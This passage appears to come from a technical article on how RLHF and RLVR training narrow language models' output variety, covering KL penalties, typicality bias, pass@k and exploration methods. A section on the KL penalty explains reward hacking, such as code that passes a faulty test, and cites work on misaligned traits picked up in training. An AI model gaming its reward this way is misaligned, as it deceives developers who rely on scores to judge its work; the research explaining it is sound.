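A strong penalty also has a drawback, because it preserves the probability of poor answers too. Suppose the reference model gives the lighthouse openings their temperature 1 probabilities, so the storm is eight times as likely as the talking lamp, but the lamp's reward is 0.2 higher. At β = 1, the storm remains about 6.5 times as likely as the lamp. At β = 0.1 the two are almost equally likely, and at β = 0.01 the lamp is about 60 million times as likely as the storm. A weak penalty therefore concentrates probability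 on whatever scores highest, including an unusual answer if the judges like it. If the rewards are equal, the reference ratio stays the same at every β.

These figures describe the end point of perfect training. Real runs stop earlier, and the figures don't predict how far a given run will go. GX-Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on chat prompts, with a reward model scoring its answers. The average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8, while mean embedding distance fell by 12%, from 0.220 to 0.193. The average number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, with a standard error of about 0.25 on each figure. Olmo 3's final training stage also changed average variety only slightly, even without a KL penalty.

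### Why reversing the KL divergence is not a cure

The penalty in RLHF, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence. It averages over the trained model's answers, so it heavily penalizes answers that the reference model would hardly ever give, but only lightly penalizes dropping answers that the reference model often gives. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers and heavily penalizes dropping them. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", so switching to forward KL looks like an easy way to preserve diversity.

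That contrast comes from fitting simple distributions to complicated ones. If we fit a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL settles on one peak and forward KL stretches across both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a flexible distribution can match both peaks under either measure, and a large language model is very flexible. In preference training, moreover, the divergence is only a penalty on a search for reward, and the forward version leads to a different optimum:

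π*(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The table applies both formulas to two answers that start out equally likely and have rewards 0.1 apart.

| β | Ratio with reverse KL | Ratio with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

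Forward KL gives a much less extreme ratio when β is small, but 200 to 1 is still a collapse from the user's point of view. The lower-scoring answer has a probability of 0.5% and would appear in about one in thirteen batches of sixteen answers. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, rather than on the type of KL.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for training with checkable rewards. They group similar solutions into strategies and assume each strategy's reward stays fixed over a short stretch of training. The best strategy then takes nearly all the probability once the reward gap is large enough relative to β, under either a KL penalty or a Jensen–Shannon penalty (another measure of the distance between distributions). The required gap depends on the penalty.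 For the two answers in the table, the better one reaches 99% probability when the gap is 4.6 times β under reverse KL and 49.5 times β under forward KL.

The choice of penalty can still matter in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that reverse KL worked better. According to the paper, this is probably because forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning. A developer training a model to write fiction might want that extra entropy.

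### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that familiar answers earn the highest reward because of how human raters judge text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect raters to favour typical text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias.

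They measured how typical a text is by the probability that a base model gives it. Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

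In a broader check, they took 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four preference datasets and used five base models to measure how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one. The rates ran from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance would give 50%. The lowest rates, 51.6–56.4%, were for OpenAI's summarization data, which people had labelled. The rates for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, were 57.5–60.2%, so replacing human raters with a model does not seem to remove the pattern.

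The broader check does not control for quality, so preferred answers may be more probable because they contain fewer mistakes. The HelpSteer test is stronger, but it controls only for correctness. Clearer or better organised answers may also be more probable under a base model, and raters would rightly find them more helpful. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect real quality.

If the bias exists, the formula for π* shows what it does. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

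r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real quality. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the added term into π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains π_ref(y) once, so the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor varies, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 is the same as lowering the temperature, in this case to 1/(1 + α/β). If α is two-thirds of β, the lighthouse openings move from the temperature 1 column to the temperature 0.6 column, but training makes this change in the model's weights.

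In the temperature 1 column, the storm is four times as likely as the ship that fails to arrive. Suppose all five openings are equally good, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The exponent is then 6, so the 4 to 1 ratio becomes 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, and the storm ends up with 98.4% of the probability. Raters with α = 0.5 would choose the storm over the ship two times out of three, which is not an extreme bias. With β at 1, the same bias would produce a ratio of only 8 to 1.

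The example shows how the formula works but does not predict its effect on a real model. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 in the formula. Sharpening would then be almost absent at β = 0.1, where the exponent is 1.03, and severe at β = 0.001, where it is 3.9.

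The derivation also uses the same model to measure typicality and to anchor the KL penalty. Developers normally anchor the penalty to a model that has already been through SFT (π_SFT). If raters' sense of the familiar follows the base model (π_base) instead, the optimum for equally good answers is π_SFT(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β). The optimum then keeps any narrowing from SFT, and the raters' bias adds to it.

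Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as more fundamental than flaws in the training algorithm, because it would persist with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization. But the two are harder to separate in the algebra, because the loss of variety depends on the strength of the bias, α, divided by β, which is a setting of the algorithm. A direct test would be to train one model on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers are equally typical, then compare how varied the models' answers are.

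### What one reward does with raters who disagree

Raters often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite rater agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two well-known RLHF projects. A reward model that gives each answer one score has to combine the raters' differing preferences into a single ranking.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the opening with the letter and 40% prefer the one with the storm. The fitted reward gap is log 1.5, or 0.41. If the reference model finds the two openings equally likely, the odds of the letter over the storm under π* are 1.5^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model produces each opening as often as raters prefer it. At β = 0.1 they are 58 to 1, and the opening that 40% of raters preferred appears 1.7% of the time. The calculation is the same whether every rater is unsure and leans slightly towards the letter or two groups have firm and opposite tastes. The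 two cases cannot be distinguished from separate pairwise choices without a record of who made them.

With three or more answers, the highest reward need not even go to the majority's favourite. Suppose 55 raters rank the openings lamp, storm, letter, and 45 rank them storm, letter, lamp. The lamp beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so a majority vote on each pair would choose it. If the data contain every pair equally often, the reward model produces a different ranking:

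| Opening | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted reward (lamp = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Lamp | 55% | 0 |
| Letter | 22.5% | −0.99 |

The storm comes first because nobody ranks it last. Ranking answers by reward gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its total wins against all the others. This is because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer actually had, and answers with higher rewards have more predicted wins. In this example, the fitted model predicts that 37% of raters will choose the lamp over the storm, although 55% do.

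At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, the storm would be about 200 times as likely as the lamp, so the 55 raters who like the lamp best would almost never see it. A majority rule would fail the other 45 in the same way, because it also picks one winner for everyone. In this example, the Borda ranking favours a broadly acceptable opening over a strange one that some raters love and others dislike just as strongly.

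More data of the same kind would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same compromise. Skobelev and colleagues note that typicality bias and differences between raters are properties of the whole population, so their effects persist as the dataset grows.

### Tests with hiding places, numbers and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base models with several post-trained versions. These included checkpoints from Tulu 3, an open training recipe with separate SFT, DPO and final reinforcement learning stages. In one test, the model played hide-and-seek against a program that could read the model's probabilities and always searched the likeliest hiding place. With seven places to choose from, a player who hides at random escapes 86% of the time. The models escaped this often:

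| Checkpoint | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| After SFT | 40.9% | 53.1% |
| After DPO | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Final | 22.4% | 33.2% |

At both model sizes, SFT lowered the score more than DPO did, but DPO still lowered it by another 16 to 18 points. Preference training therefore made the models more predictable, although predictability had no benefit on this task.

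West and Potts also asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. An exponent above 1 would amplify an existing habit of the base model in this way. However, it cannot fully explain the problem, which persisted after they used temperature to account for differences in entropy.

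In their poetry experiment, people judged originality directly. The 70-billion-parameter base model and two post-trained versions, Llama-Instruct and the final Tulu model, wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, the researchers took five random poems from each model and held three contests, one each for originality, pleasantness and simple preference. Crowd workers compared the poems in pairs, with 60 comparisons per contest and 720 in total. The table shows how many of the four contests each model won on each criterion.

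| Model | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Across the poems, the average rank correlation with preference was 0.34 for pleasantness and −0.08 for originality. The base model won on preference only once, and its poems generally placed low, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15.

The sample is too small to show that people dislike originality. Each of the 15 poems appeared in only eight of the 60 comparisons on average, and a correlation of −0.08 from four topics is hard to tell from zero. Short poems about everyday subjects may also give people little reason to value originality. But preference training uses the same kind of judgement as the preference contests. If a reward model reproduced these rankings, it would score pleasant poems somewhat higher, and originality would add almost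 nothing to a poem's score.

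## Exploration and exploitation in training with checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers. A program that compares a final number with the known result gives no extra reward for familiar wording, so typicality bias cannot enter through the reward. RLVR can still narrow the range of a model's answers, because the model learns from its own answers.

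Computing time limits how many answers the model can sample for each prompt, so developers have to balance exploitation (repeating answers that have scored well) against exploration (trying answers whose reward is uncertain). Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no separate mechanism for exploration and relies on random sampling to produce unusual answers.

### One update with eight samples

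Suppose GRPO samples a group of eight answers to one prompt, and the checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. GRPO then computes an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The size of the advantage sets how strongly training pushes an answer's probability up or down.

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
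|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

In a group of eight answers, a single correct answer counts seven times as much as each correct answer does when seven are right. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the group produces no update.

Suppose a mathematics problem has three valid methods. The model uses algebra 30% of the time, a diagram 10% and a proof by contradiction 1%, and it gets the problem wrong the other 59%. One group of eight samples contains three algebra solutions, one diagram and four wrong answers, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. In a simplified model with one adjustable score per method, each score changes by the sum of the advantages of that method's samples, divided by eight and multiplied by a step size. The table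 uses a step size of 1, which exaggerates the change.

| Method | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 30% | +0.375 | 47.6% |
| Diagram | 10% | +0.125 | 12.3% |
| Contradiction | 1% | 0 | 1.1% |
| Wrong answers | 59% | −0.5 | 39.0% |

Algebra was three times as likely as the diagram and is now 3.9 times as likely, although both are correct. The proof by contradiction became slightly more likely, but only because the wrong answers became less likely. It has a 7.7% chance of appearing in any group of eight answers, and its score cannot rise until it appears. A real language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so training on one method may also make an unsampled method more likely as a side effect, even though the checker has not marked it.

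GRPO belongs to a family of methods called policy gradient. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved that with rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, the basic form of policy gradient has the same loss as supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers the model has just sampled. Unlike a fixed training set, these examples change as the model does. The researchers trained a very small model to find routes through a network of 100 points. Further fine-tuning on a fixed set of routes lowered its accuracy on new pairs of points, while policy gradient raised it, because sampling kept adding correct routes that the fixed set did not contain. Training on its own samples can also narrow the range of the model's answers, since the examples are only as varied as the correct answers it samples.

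### Equal rewards keep the old proportions

Checkers usually give every correct answer the same reward. The best possible model under a KL penalty of any strength therefore keeps the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds for both forward and reverse KL.

In the example above, removing all the wrong answers while keeping these ratios would give algebra 73%, the diagram 24% and the proof by contradiction 2.4%. Every correct method's probability grows by the same factor, at most 1/0.41, or about 2.4, so a weaker penalty does not help a rare method catch up with a common one. This result does not predict a collapse among correct answers, but if the starting model strongly favors one correct method, the optimal model will too.

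GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, by asking it for a random number that was either 1 or 2. The reward was 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They ran the training with several penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward, the model ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the starting model already favoured. When the researchers adjusted the rewards of correct answers to offset their different starting probabilities, the model learned in many runs to produce both numbers about equally often.

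The equal-reward formula explains why training did not make the two numbers equally likely, but not why some runs apparently settled on 2. The number 2 was less likely than 1 at the start, and under the formula 1 would remain more likely.

Some training methods have an even narrower optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies self-distillation in which a copy of the model sees one correct answer and uses it to grade other answers token by token. Common answers resemble the demonstration more often, so they earn more credit. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions, GRPO with any KL penalty kept both groups, while self-distillation kept only the group that the starting model slightly favoured, at every penalty strength.

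### How sampling noise reinforces itself

Suppose two correct answers, A and B, start out equally likely, and by luck a group contains five samples of A, two of B and one wrong answer. Training then raises A's probability more than B's. The next group will probably contain more A than B, so A gains again. The reward does not correct the imbalance, because both answers are correct.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, proved where this leads in a bandit, a standard simplified problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options. Their list has K good options with reward 1 and one bad option with reward 0. The learner has a separate score for each option and chooses each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If training uses GRPO or REINFORCE (a simpler policy-gradient method), has no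 KL penalty and takes small enough steps, then with probability 1

the largest probability among the good options → 1 as the number of updates → ∞.

The learner ends up with one good option, even though the others are equally good. With a KL penalty, REINFORCE provably keeps the good options in the proportions they had at the start, if training converges. The penalty prevents the collapse but cannot add variety that the starting model lacked.

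The theorem does not give the rate of collapse, and for GRPO the last part may be very slow. GRPO makes no update from a group in which every answer is correct. If 1% of answers are wrong, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a mistake, and if 0.1% are wrong, only 0.8% do. The updates that cause the drift therefore become rare as the model improves. REINFORCE does not subtract a group average, so it keeps updating on correct answers.

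Wang and colleagues saw the full collapse with basic policy gradient on their network problem. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but the number of different correct routes in 100 samples kept falling until each pair had only one. As the routes became less varied, further training also lowered accuracy on new pairs.

### Why direct reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 kept most variety

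Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average and at least 71% on every task, even though the recipe for reinforcement learning has no KL penalty and the theorem might therefore seem to predict a collapse.

The theorem describes endless updates on one short list of answers. Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts and stopped after a limited number of steps, so no single prompt received nearly that many updates. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that developers rarely train models to convergence, and that models usually stay close to their starting point even without a penalty for drifting. Consistent with this, the RL-Zero models' first attempts at school-level word problems succeeded about as often as the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues also found that with sixteen attempts, all the models they tested solved 94–97% of these problems.

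The average also covers many tasks, such as stories, that were not rewarded. The 93% therefore shows that a limited run of reinforcement learning need not reduce variety outside the tasks it rewards, though longer or more successful training could do more harm. Another model lost much of its variety after reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) counted 3.2 different opening phrases among sixteen of that model's answers to competition problems, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

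### Entropy and reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how a model's accuracy rises as its entropy falls. In runs that did nothing to keep entropy up, a simple curve fitted the results:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on test problems, H is the entropy of the model's next-token choices, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With entropy in natural units, exp(H) is the effective number of next tokens, and accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. If a were 0.5, accuracy would rise by 15 percentage points as the effective number fell from 1.4 to 1.1. When the number reaches 1, accuracy is at its ceiling of b − a. A model that loses nearly all its entropy early in training therefore has little room to improve later.

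Entropy falls when wrong answers lose probability, which is the purpose of the training, so the fit does not prove that a model must give up good alternatives to become more accurate. Token entropy is also a poor measure of useful variety. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that they could not tell from it whether answers used different strategies or whether extra attempts solved new problems.

Training can also reduce a model's variety while barely improving its accuracy. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes over its training problems. Between passes 5 and 20, the model's average first-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

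### Does RLVR add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

These figures are examples of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can improve a model's results with one attempt per problem (k = 1) but worsen them with many attempts (large k). Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while the trained model has an 80% chance on half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 40% of the set on average and the base model solves 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves 99.4% on average and the trained model solves 50%.

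*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found this kind of reversal in real models. RLVR models did better than their base models with few attempts but worse with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but does not extend what it can solve.

Chen and colleagues reply that falling pass@256 is a poor test of whether training added anything. If the model gets one correct answer out of eight on a problem, its estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 within 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further training on that problem can make the solutions less varied but cannot usefully raise pass@256. In their run, the share of training problems with seven or eight correct answers out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later updates went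 to problems that the model had nearly mastered.

The argument is slightly overstated, because one success in eight may be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a pass@256 of 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. But Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained only on problems where all eight answers in the group were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their rewards were +1 and −1, so eight failures could still push the model away from the failed answers. GRPO would have subtracted the group's average reward, leaving no training signal.

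They also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in ordinary training, but more problems stopped being solvable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GRPO, which lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems even when the total number it can solve falls.

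Whether these gains are new abilities depends on what counts as new. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts, so some "unsolvable" problems were probably just very hard for the base model. When k is large, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

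*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes the probabilities of outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors, which supports Yue and colleagues. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced a small fraction of the base model's token choices with those of the trained model. This kept most of the accuracy gain and produced more variety and a higher pass@256 than full reinforcement learning. Sharpening the base model's probabilities did not consistently recover the gain on AIME, so the trained model had learned to make a few decisions differently as well as more confidently.

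*LUMOS* (2026) suggests that the effect of RLVR also depends on model size, with RLVR building real reasoning ability in smaller models but mainly making sampling more efficient at 32 billion parameters. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing accuracy on problems the models had and had not seen in training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR stalls because models produce no correct answers to reinforce on the problems that most need a new approach, and that training on problems in a suitable order can get past this limit.

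On this evidence, ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already produce. It also adds a smaller number of solutions that were absent or very rare, and loses some that the base model could produce. The loss matters more for creative work, where a user may want the rare answer itself and not just any correct one.

### The KL penalty, discovery and reward hacking

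A developer who wants more discovery can weaken the KL penalty, but this also makes reward hacking easier. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that passes a faulty test. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives reward hacking as the reason for including the penalty in RLHF. A strong penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, including its variety and safe habits, but limits how far it can move towards better answers.

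In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) compared penalties on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had first lightly fine-tuned. The table gives averages over three sets of mathematics problems. The last row shows their own method, which loosens the penalty at points where the model is uncertain.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 26.6% | 71.4% |
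| GRPO without KL | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| SAGE, branch version | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Removing the penalty produced higher rewards in training but slightly lower scores on both tests, which Lee and colleagues attribute to overfitting the reward. On individual problem sets, the pass@1 scores of the two versions varied by about 2 to 6 points between seeds, so the 0.8-point gap between their averages is weak evidence of a real difference.

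An experiment with supervised training shows more clearly how a strong penalty can reduce accuracy. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies how a model can pick up an unwanted trait from another model's outputs. Without a penalty, 29.6% of the trained model's answers were misaligned and its accuracy on the intended task was 99.9%. These figures fell to 9.9% and 91.1% at a penalty strength of 2, and to 3.6% and 87.6% at a strength of 5. A more selective penalty, which limited movement only along a direction linked to the trait, cut misaligned answers to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. The trade-off therefore comes partly from penalising all change equally.

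The penalty also gives limited protection against reward hacking. If a checker accepts both honest solutions and hacks, they earn the same reward, so the optimum keeps them in the same ratio as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces 9% honest solutions, 1% hacks and 90% rejected answers. With a weak penalty, the optimum approaches 90% honest solutions and 10% hacks, so hacks become ten times as common. A strong penalty would limit the growth of hacks, but it would limit the growth of honest solutions equally.

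In one case reported in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger KL penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training was already reducing the share of hacks among accepted answers, and the penalty pulled the model back towards its original mixture. But training does not always reduce hacks. In another of the paper's experiments, their share ranged from 5.1% to 100%, depending on the settings. The general reason a KL penalty can do harm, according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), is that it limits how much the model changes but not the direction of the change.

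Other safeguards may work better than a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises how sharply the expected reward responds to small changes in the weights. In its RLHF and mathematics experiments, this worked better than either using the KL penalty or removing it. Developers therefore have options besides a strong or weak KL penalty, although each safeguard depends on assumptions about how the reward goes wrong.

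### Ways to explore more

An entropy bonus adds α times the model's entropy to the objective. Combined with a KL penalty of strength β, it changes the optimum to

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(r(y)/(α+β)).

If α equals β, the exponent on the reference probability is one half. The algebra solution started out 30 times as likely as the proof by contradiction, but would be only 5.5 times as likely at the optimum. The bonus also flattens the probabilities of wrong answers, so a bonus that is too large makes the model less accurate.

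Lee and colleagues apply the idea more selectively by changing the reference distribution in the KL penalty. Their branch version gives extra weight to continuations at tokens where entropy exceeds a threshold, because a solution can often take more than one path there. With this version, proof by contradiction appeared in 3.3% of correct AIME solutions, compared with 0.8% under ordinary GRPO. They detected the methods by keyword, so these figures are approximate. A version that favoured improbable tokens did worse, with a pass@1 of 25.2%. They observe that improbable tokens often reflect unusual wording rather than different reasoning.

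A pass@k reward gives credit when at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its effect on training depends on the slope of pass@k, which is k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. With k = 8, the slope is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training therefore shifts to harder problems and almost stops sharpening the answers to easier ones. But the reward depends only on the total chance of success, so a model with three correct methods earns no more than an equally successful model with one. If every attempt fails, the reward gives no more guidance than an ordinary one. Chen and colleagues use a related method that estimates how much each problem can still add to pass@k and directs updates to the problems that can add the most. They report higher average pass@k across a wide range of k.

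An outcome-count bonus rewards final answers that have rarely appeared before. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) proposed such bonuses in *Outcome-based exploration for LLM reasoning*. A common form in reinforcement learning is c/√N, where N is the number of times an answer has appeared and c sets the size of the bonus. An answer that has appeared 100 times gets a tenth of the bonus it got on its first appearance. Counting works for mathematics because many solutions end in the same number. It is much less useful for stories because almost every story is a new string of text, so a program would first need a way to decide which stories count as the same.

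Before reinforcement learning, Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. In small models trained on mathematics, averaging kept the variety of the early checkpoint and matched or exceeded the accuracy of the late one. Reinforcement learning from the averaged weights then reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data. Raising the sampling temperature also increased variety but lowered the accuracy of each attempt.

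They explain the benefit with a limit on average pass@k for k of 2 or more:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − ((average failure rate)² + variance of p)^(k/2)

For a given average accuracy, the limit is higher when success is spread evenly over the problems. In the earlier example of a model that solves half its problems 80% of the time and the rest never, the limit and the true value are both 48% at k = 2. At k = 256 the limit is almost 100% but the true value is 50%, so the formula is a better explanation for small k than for large k.

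### Why exploration can still end in sameness

Exploration helps training find answers with higher rewards, and training can then concentrate on the best ones. A count bonus shrinks as an answer recurs, and Lee and colleagues reduce the strength of some of their exploration methods over the course of training. Wang and colleagues' policy-gradient model benefited from discovering new routes but still ended with one route per pair. A developer who wants the final model to produce varied outputs needs an objective that is maximized by varied outputs, as well as a search that tries many answers during training.

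Wang and colleagues found one such objective in Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible next step. At its stable point, all valid next steps have the same score, so the model keeps several correct routes. This worked only when the reward was based on checking each step, and accuracy fell almost to zero when it was based only on the finished route.

Creative tasks rarely allow either kind of check. A program can verify that a story has 500 words or that a poem follows a rhyme scheme, but not that the plot is good. Without a test of quality, developers have no clear way to compute pass@k, and more exploration may only find more ways to meet the word count. Developers can substitute a reward model, but its scores may reflect the raters' preference for typical text, and wider exploration gives the language model more chances to find answers that the reward model overrates.

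## Why interesting divergence is hard to score

A program that checks a sum needs only the answer in front of it. A developer who wants stories that are both unusual and good has to score properties that a single story does not contain. Three properties matter here, and each depends on different things:

- Quality, q(x, y), depends on a prompt x and one answer y.
- Variety, V(y₁, …, yₙ), depends on a set of answers. A single answer has none.
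- Interest, I(y, reader, known works), depends on an answer, the person who reads it and what already exists.

RLHF and GRPO assign a reward to each answer individually, so they can directly reward only quality. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) notes that theories from several fields reduce creative work to two criteria, novelty and value. Value is close to quality, but novelty depends on which other works a piece is compared with.

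### Four stories and two faulty rewards

Suppose a model writes four lighthouse stories, A to D. The quality scores below are out of 10. A story's novelty is its average embedding distance from the other three. A and B are 0.1 apart, C is 0.6 from each of them, and D is 0.95 from each of the other three.

| Story | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| A. A keeper lights the lamp in a storm and saves a ship | 8 | 0.55 |
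| B. The same plot with different names | 8 | 0.55 |
| C. A couple buy a lighthouse and find that ships still steer by a lamp that went out years ago | 7 | 0.72 |
| D. A string of random words | 1 | 0.95 |

Suppose a novelist asks a model for ideas. Ideas A and B each score 8 for quality, but B repeats A, while C is different and scores 7. The novelist would want A and C, but a reward for quality alone favours A and B, which total 16 points instead of 15. This reward scores each idea separately, so B gets 8 whether or not A exists. Training on it removes C, because a model that always writes A averages 8, while one that alternates between A and C averages only 7.5.

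A reward for novelty alone has the opposite fault. It gives D the highest score, because random words are far from every real story and, if they change each time, far from one another. The experiment in which models learned to repeat different nonsense tokens shows that training can lead models to exploit this fault.

Adding the quality and novelty scores into one reward works only if the quality judge can recognise a good story that departs from the norm. Suppose the reward is quality/10 + λ × novelty. With the numbers in the table, C comes first for any λ between about 0.6 and 2.6. But if the judge undervalues C because it is unusual and gives it 5 instead of 7, no value of λ puts C first. Stories A and B tie for first until λ reaches 1.75, and after that the nonsense leads.

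Interest is also hard to score because it depends on the reader, and neither column takes the reader into account. A child who has never read a sea story may be gripped by A, and someone who has read a dozen stories about dead lamps may be bored by C. How novel an answer seems also depends on what it is compared with. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the answers formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. A weaver metaphor looks novel when compared with one model's river metaphors, but not to a person who has used several models.

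Jiang and colleagues found the same overlap on 100 open-ended requests. Average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models once produced the same motto word for word. Answers to one prompt share a subject, so some similarity is inevitable. Randomly paired answers had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but they caution that this is not a matched baseline. Human answers to the same requests would provide one.

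### How often judges pick the better text

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test whether automatic judges can recognise the better of two pieces of writing when neither has serious errors. Two creative-writing instructors outlined the tasks, and 20 language models wrote five answers to each. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers because they had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the prompt. Annotators experienced in evaluating creative work then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative and fit to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better answer and the scores differed by at least one point. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

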